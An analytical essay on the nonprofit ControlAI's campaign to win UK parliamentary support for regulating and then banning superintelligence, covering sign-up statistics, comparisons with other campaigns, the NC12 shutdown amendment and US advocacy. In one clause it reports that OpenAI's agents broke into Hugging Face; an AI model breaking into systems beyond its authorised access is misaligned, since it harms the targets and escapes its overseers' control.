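ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, began contacting UK parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. lgonza, who co-wrote an assessment of the campaign in May 2026, describes five steps:

1. Cold outreach: staff write to parliamentarians they have never met.
2. Briefing: those who accept get a meeting, usually with two members of staff.
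3. Sign-up: the staff ask the parliamentarian to sign a prepared statement.
4. Public statement: some signatories go on to speak about the danger in their own words.
5. Parliamentary action: a few propose amendments or call debates.

The short prepared statement begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and AI executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for helping science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it calls on the UK to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

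A signature is better evidence that a parliamentarian supports regulation than that they believe in extinction. The statement's sentence about extinction describes what other people have said, so parliamentarians can sign without predicting extinction themselves. The statement also doesn't mention a pause or a ban, and a Labour member who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it had already promised. Signing still means taking a public position on an unusual subject, and ControlAI had been told at the outset that no legislator would support such strong wording.

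### What the sign-up figures measure

García Martínez, a policy adviser at ControlAI, reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. They were divided fairly evenly between the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About one in three signed. A year later, after more than 160 meetings, ControlAI reported that 48.5 per cent had signed.

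If ControlAI counted both figures the same way, the first 70 meetings produced about 23 signatures and all 160 produced about 78. The later 90 meetings would then have produced about 55, a rate of roughly 60 per cent. The briefers may have improved with practice, or the growing list of signatories may have reassured later ones. But some people from the early meetings probably signed months afterwards, and the later figure excludes anyone who supported the campaign before meeting its staff, while the first figure may not.

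By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster. They were gathered over 16 months, a rate of about 94 a year. Roughly three members of staff worked on briefing UK parliamentarians, so each recruited about 31 signatories a year. Dividing by ControlAI's whole staff, which was between 9 and 15 people, would give between 6 and 10 each. That range is too low because some of those people worked on other countries, but the figure of 31 leaves out the work that went into the group's publicity.

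Since 48.5 per cent of 160 meetings is roughly 78, about 47 of the 125 signatories may have signed for reasons other than a briefing. Some signed by email, and ControlAI attributes 5 to 10 signatures to the more than 10,000 emails that its British subscribers sent.

The conversion rate also applies only to legislators who agreed to meet. The 125 signatories were about 9 per cent of all UK parliamentarians, which implies a total of roughly 1,400. If ControlAI wrote to all of them, about 11 per cent accepted a meeting and half of those signed. Legislators who spend 45 minutes hearing about AI risk are probably more receptive than their colleagues, so ControlAI could not expect to persuade half of the rest.

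### What got in the way and what helped

García Martínez found ignorance and overwork more often than opposition. Between 80 and 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using tools like ChatGPT for simple tasks. One aide told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords had none.

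Other obstacles were beliefs that people mentioned only when she asked. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk. Some thought an AI would have to be conscious or evil to deceive its developers. Others were defeatist and asked how governments could manage powerful AI when they had failed to remove suicide videos from the internet. She answered that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology.

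Citing people with more authority seemed to help most. An unknown adviser who says that AI could cause extinction has to prove it, so García Martínez handed parliamentarians the May 2023 statement and let them read the names of the signatories. Some parliamentarians suspected the executives who had signed of hyping their products to attract investors, a suspicion that the conservatives in Engagious' focus groups may have shared. In response, she pointed to Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had risked losing valuable shares.

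She also gives more practical advice:

- Replace technical terms with plain explanations, and leave the listener with a phrase worth repeating, such as "AI is grown, not built", because members have to defend their position in their own words.
- Bring polls and press cuttings. A YouGov survey for ControlAI found that 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.
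- Keep writing to people who do not reply, and ask everyone for an introduction to a colleague.
- End with a specific request, and judge the meeting by whether the person does something, since British parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that it was a waste of time.

The advice about polite listeners is a good reason to distrust any advocate's claim that a meeting "went well". Most of the other advice is sensible but untested. García Martínez recommends keeping about 80 per cent of a pitch the same and experimenting with the rest, but a briefer can easily learn the wrong lesson this way. If one person in three usually signs, a briefer who tries a new example in ten meetings has about a one in five chance of getting five or more signatures even if the example makes no difference.

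Her account of overworked offices is consistent with stronger evidence. Zelizer's randomised briefings raised cosponsorship in a state legislature with few staff, and Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts that free expertise is most useful to a busy ally.

### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Both of its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declare this conflict of interest and say that they gave ControlAI the chance to comment on a draft. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

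They chose campaigns that differed in method, size and subject, then gathered figures on each one's supporters, duration and staff. The table shows ControlAI and the six campaigns that recruited parliamentarians. It omits the other two, which collected pledges from local councillors and from voters. The last column is the yearly rate divided by the estimated number of staff who worked on parliamentary advocacy.

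| Campaign | What supporters did | Supporters | Duration | Per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Signed a statement on AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| People's Pledge | Backed a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | Backed a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Signed a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
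| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Signed letters against climate policies | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Endorsed broad principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK | Joined parliamentary groups on development | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

The commitments are very unequal. Joining a parliamentary group requires almost nothing of a member, while backing a particular bill can annoy party leaders. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as demanding, which seems fair compared with joining a group. But ControlAI's statement names no bill, whereas Zero Hour's supporters endorsed one.

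lgonza's conclusion is stronger than the figures support. ControlAI recruited quickly, but Zero Hour may have recruited faster per member of staff, depending on whether it had one parliamentary advocate or two. The People's Pledge recruited only MPs, and it did so at well over twice the rate of ControlAI, which had about 46 MPs among its signatories, or 35 a year.

Comparing a young campaign with old ones also makes the young one look better, because the supporters who are easiest to persuade tend to sign first. ControlAI may already have been slowing down. It had at least 110 British supporters by the end of January 2026, according to a summary of its results on an online forum (Andrea, 2026), so it gained at most 15 over the next three months. That is a pace of no more than 60 a year, though its staff were also working on legislation by then.

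Other features of the comparison put ControlAI at a disadvantage. The writers chose well-known and fairly successful campaigns, which are harder to beat than average ones. Several of these campaigns also started with famous supporters, allies in Parliament or a public that already cared. When ControlAI began, the writers could find only one serving legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement about extinction from AI.

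The two campaigns that did most to change British policy, the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, did more than collect signatures. The Big Ask persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. The People's Pledge had the support of the public and much of the press, and a referendum followed.

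lgonza also counted who was meeting ministers. Between October 2024 and December 2025, official records list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. These figures do not show that the companies got what they wanted, and ControlAI had concentrated on ordinary members rather than ministers. But in Britain the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable and usually has the votes to defeat a proposal it dislikes. A hundred supportive backbenchers may matter less than one minister.

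### Amendment NC12

The campaign's supporters started to act in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

The amendment, known as NC12, would have let ministers give themselves the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the text. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale loss of life, and would have had to explain the decision to Parliament within seven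 days. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it.

Sobel told the Commons on 2 June that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). He said the power would cover both AI-driven cyber-attacks and the development of superintelligence in British data centres. The wording seems narrower, because it applied to AI systems already available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A company could apparently have kept training a dangerous model that it had not released. Superintelligence was named only in a list of subjects that ministers would have to report on every six months.

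MPs debated the bill on 16 June but did not vote on NC12. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, they rejected three other amendments, each by at least 84 votes, then passed the bill without NC12. That amendment would probably have lost too. Because there was no vote on it, nobody knows how many of the MPs who had signed ControlAI's statement would have defied the government.

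After the defeat, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers when the bill reached the Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The headline refers to the objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology. A British off switch would do little about a model running in a data centre abroad.

On 19 October the government proposed an AI clause of its own. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose was to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. ControlAI's supporters could reasonably claim some credit, since they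 had put AI emergencies on the agenda for this bill. But after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the government might have added such a clause without any campaign.

### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI's request became more radical during 2026. By August its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, was calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to impose one. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Bills like Sobel's, which a backbencher introduces with a short speech, seldom pass without the government's help.

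ControlAI's statement on regulation had 93 signatories at Westminster in May, and its letter supporting a ban had more than 70 in September. Asking for a ban therefore did not drive away most of the support. The comparison is loose, because the break-in came between the two, some people may have signed only one, and by September ControlAI had spent almost two years getting to know the people it was asking. A group that proposed a ban at its first meeting might have done much worse.

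Members of other parties have also taken up the subject. In October, Mansfield (2026) reported in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, wanted binding rules, restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement. In November, Davies (2026) announced the debate in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. A debate can force a minister to respond in public, but it does not change the law.

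### Hearings in Canada, meetings in Washington

In Canada, a single ControlAI employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Andrea credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. The witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and two people from ControlAI. The committees invited so many people who share ControlAI's concerns that its briefings seem to have had some influence. But Parliament might have held hearings anyway, since Canada is home to Bengio and Hinton.

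The most detailed American account is less encouraging about bans. Green-Lowe, executive director of the Center for AI Policy, wrote in 2025 that his group had held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, with an average of about six staff. When they raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, the usual result was "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting". When they proposed compulsory safety audits, congressional staff invited them back, introduced them to more senior colleagues and asked what they thought of draft bills.

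Green-Lowe thought an enforceable global moratorium would protect people better than audits, but he saw no way to make progress on one, so he chose audits. His group's model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced systems and let a small government office block a release if its audit was inadequate. He argued that the bill would also make a later pause easier, because the government did not know who owned the most advanced chips and would need months to hire people who could find out.

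The narrower request, for audits, drew attention, and three senior members' offices accepted the group's edits to their bills, but none of those bills passed. Green-Lowe blames an unusually unproductive Congress. That is plausible, but if he is right, the meetings cannot show whether legislators would support audits or were only willing to discuss them politely. His organisation was running out of money when he wrote, and he said it would close within 30 days unless donors stepped in.

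He observed that congressional staff often asked what other groups thought of a proposal, because they did not want to spend effort on a bill that could not pass. He also noted that even modest bills can lack supporters. The Center for AI Policy was the only organisation listed as endorsing a bill that would have provided $5 million to help laboratories check who was ordering synthetic DNA.

Green-Lowe says other groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked for less than his did. They focused on measures such as funding for voluntary standards and a public computing resource. He expected Congress to pass these measures whenever it turned to AI, and thought his group could add more by pushing for mandatory rules.

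ControlAI has taken the opposite approach in Washington, where it asks for a global prohibition and refuses to support measures that it thinks would not prevent extinction, such as moratoriums on data centres. It has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, according to ControlAI's page on its American work, and has helped constituents send over 195,000 messages. A group asking for a ban can therefore get meetings, but ControlAI does not say how many of the people it briefed now support one. The idea had at least some support in Congress by September 2026, when Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

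Green-Lowe's experience and ControlAI's can be reconciled. Both groups were open about their fear of catastrophe, and both found people willing to listen. Until 2026, ControlAI combined that warning in Britain with a request for regulation, much as the Center for AI Policy did in Washington. The blank stares came in response to proposals for a ban or pause between 2023 and 2025, when congressional staff had seen far less of what AI could do. These accounts give more reason to worry about asking for too much too early than about mentioning extinction.

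### How to test a briefing

ControlAI could test whether its briefings change votes by choosing at random which legislators to brief first. The simplest design would offer meetings to half of the legislators who have not yet signed, then compare how the two halves vote on a relevant amendment. This would probably fail to detect an effect. If 11 per cent of those invited accept, and the briefing raises support among those who attend by 10 percentage points, support in the whole invited half rises by about 1 point. With 250 legislators in each half and 20 per cent voting yes without a briefing, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be 3.6 points.

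In a better design, ControlAI would take the people who have agreed to meet and brief a random half of them before the vote and the other half afterwards. It would count everyone in their assigned group, including those who cancelled. If 20 per cent of the unbriefed and 30 per cent of the briefed voted yes, a trial with 80 people in each group could easily miss the difference, because the standard error of the difference would be nearly 7 points. With 400 in each group, the error would be about 3 points, which is usually small enough to detect it.

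That is more people than ControlAI has met in Britain, and British MPs usually vote as their party tells them. American state legislatures are more promising, because together they have over 7,000 members and often vote on AI bills. Varying the request at random would also test Green-Lowe's impression about blank stares.

Three people cannot brief hundreds of legislators at once, so many legislators have to wait in any case. Advocates may dislike making a willing legislator wait, but drawing lots for the order would have almost no downside.
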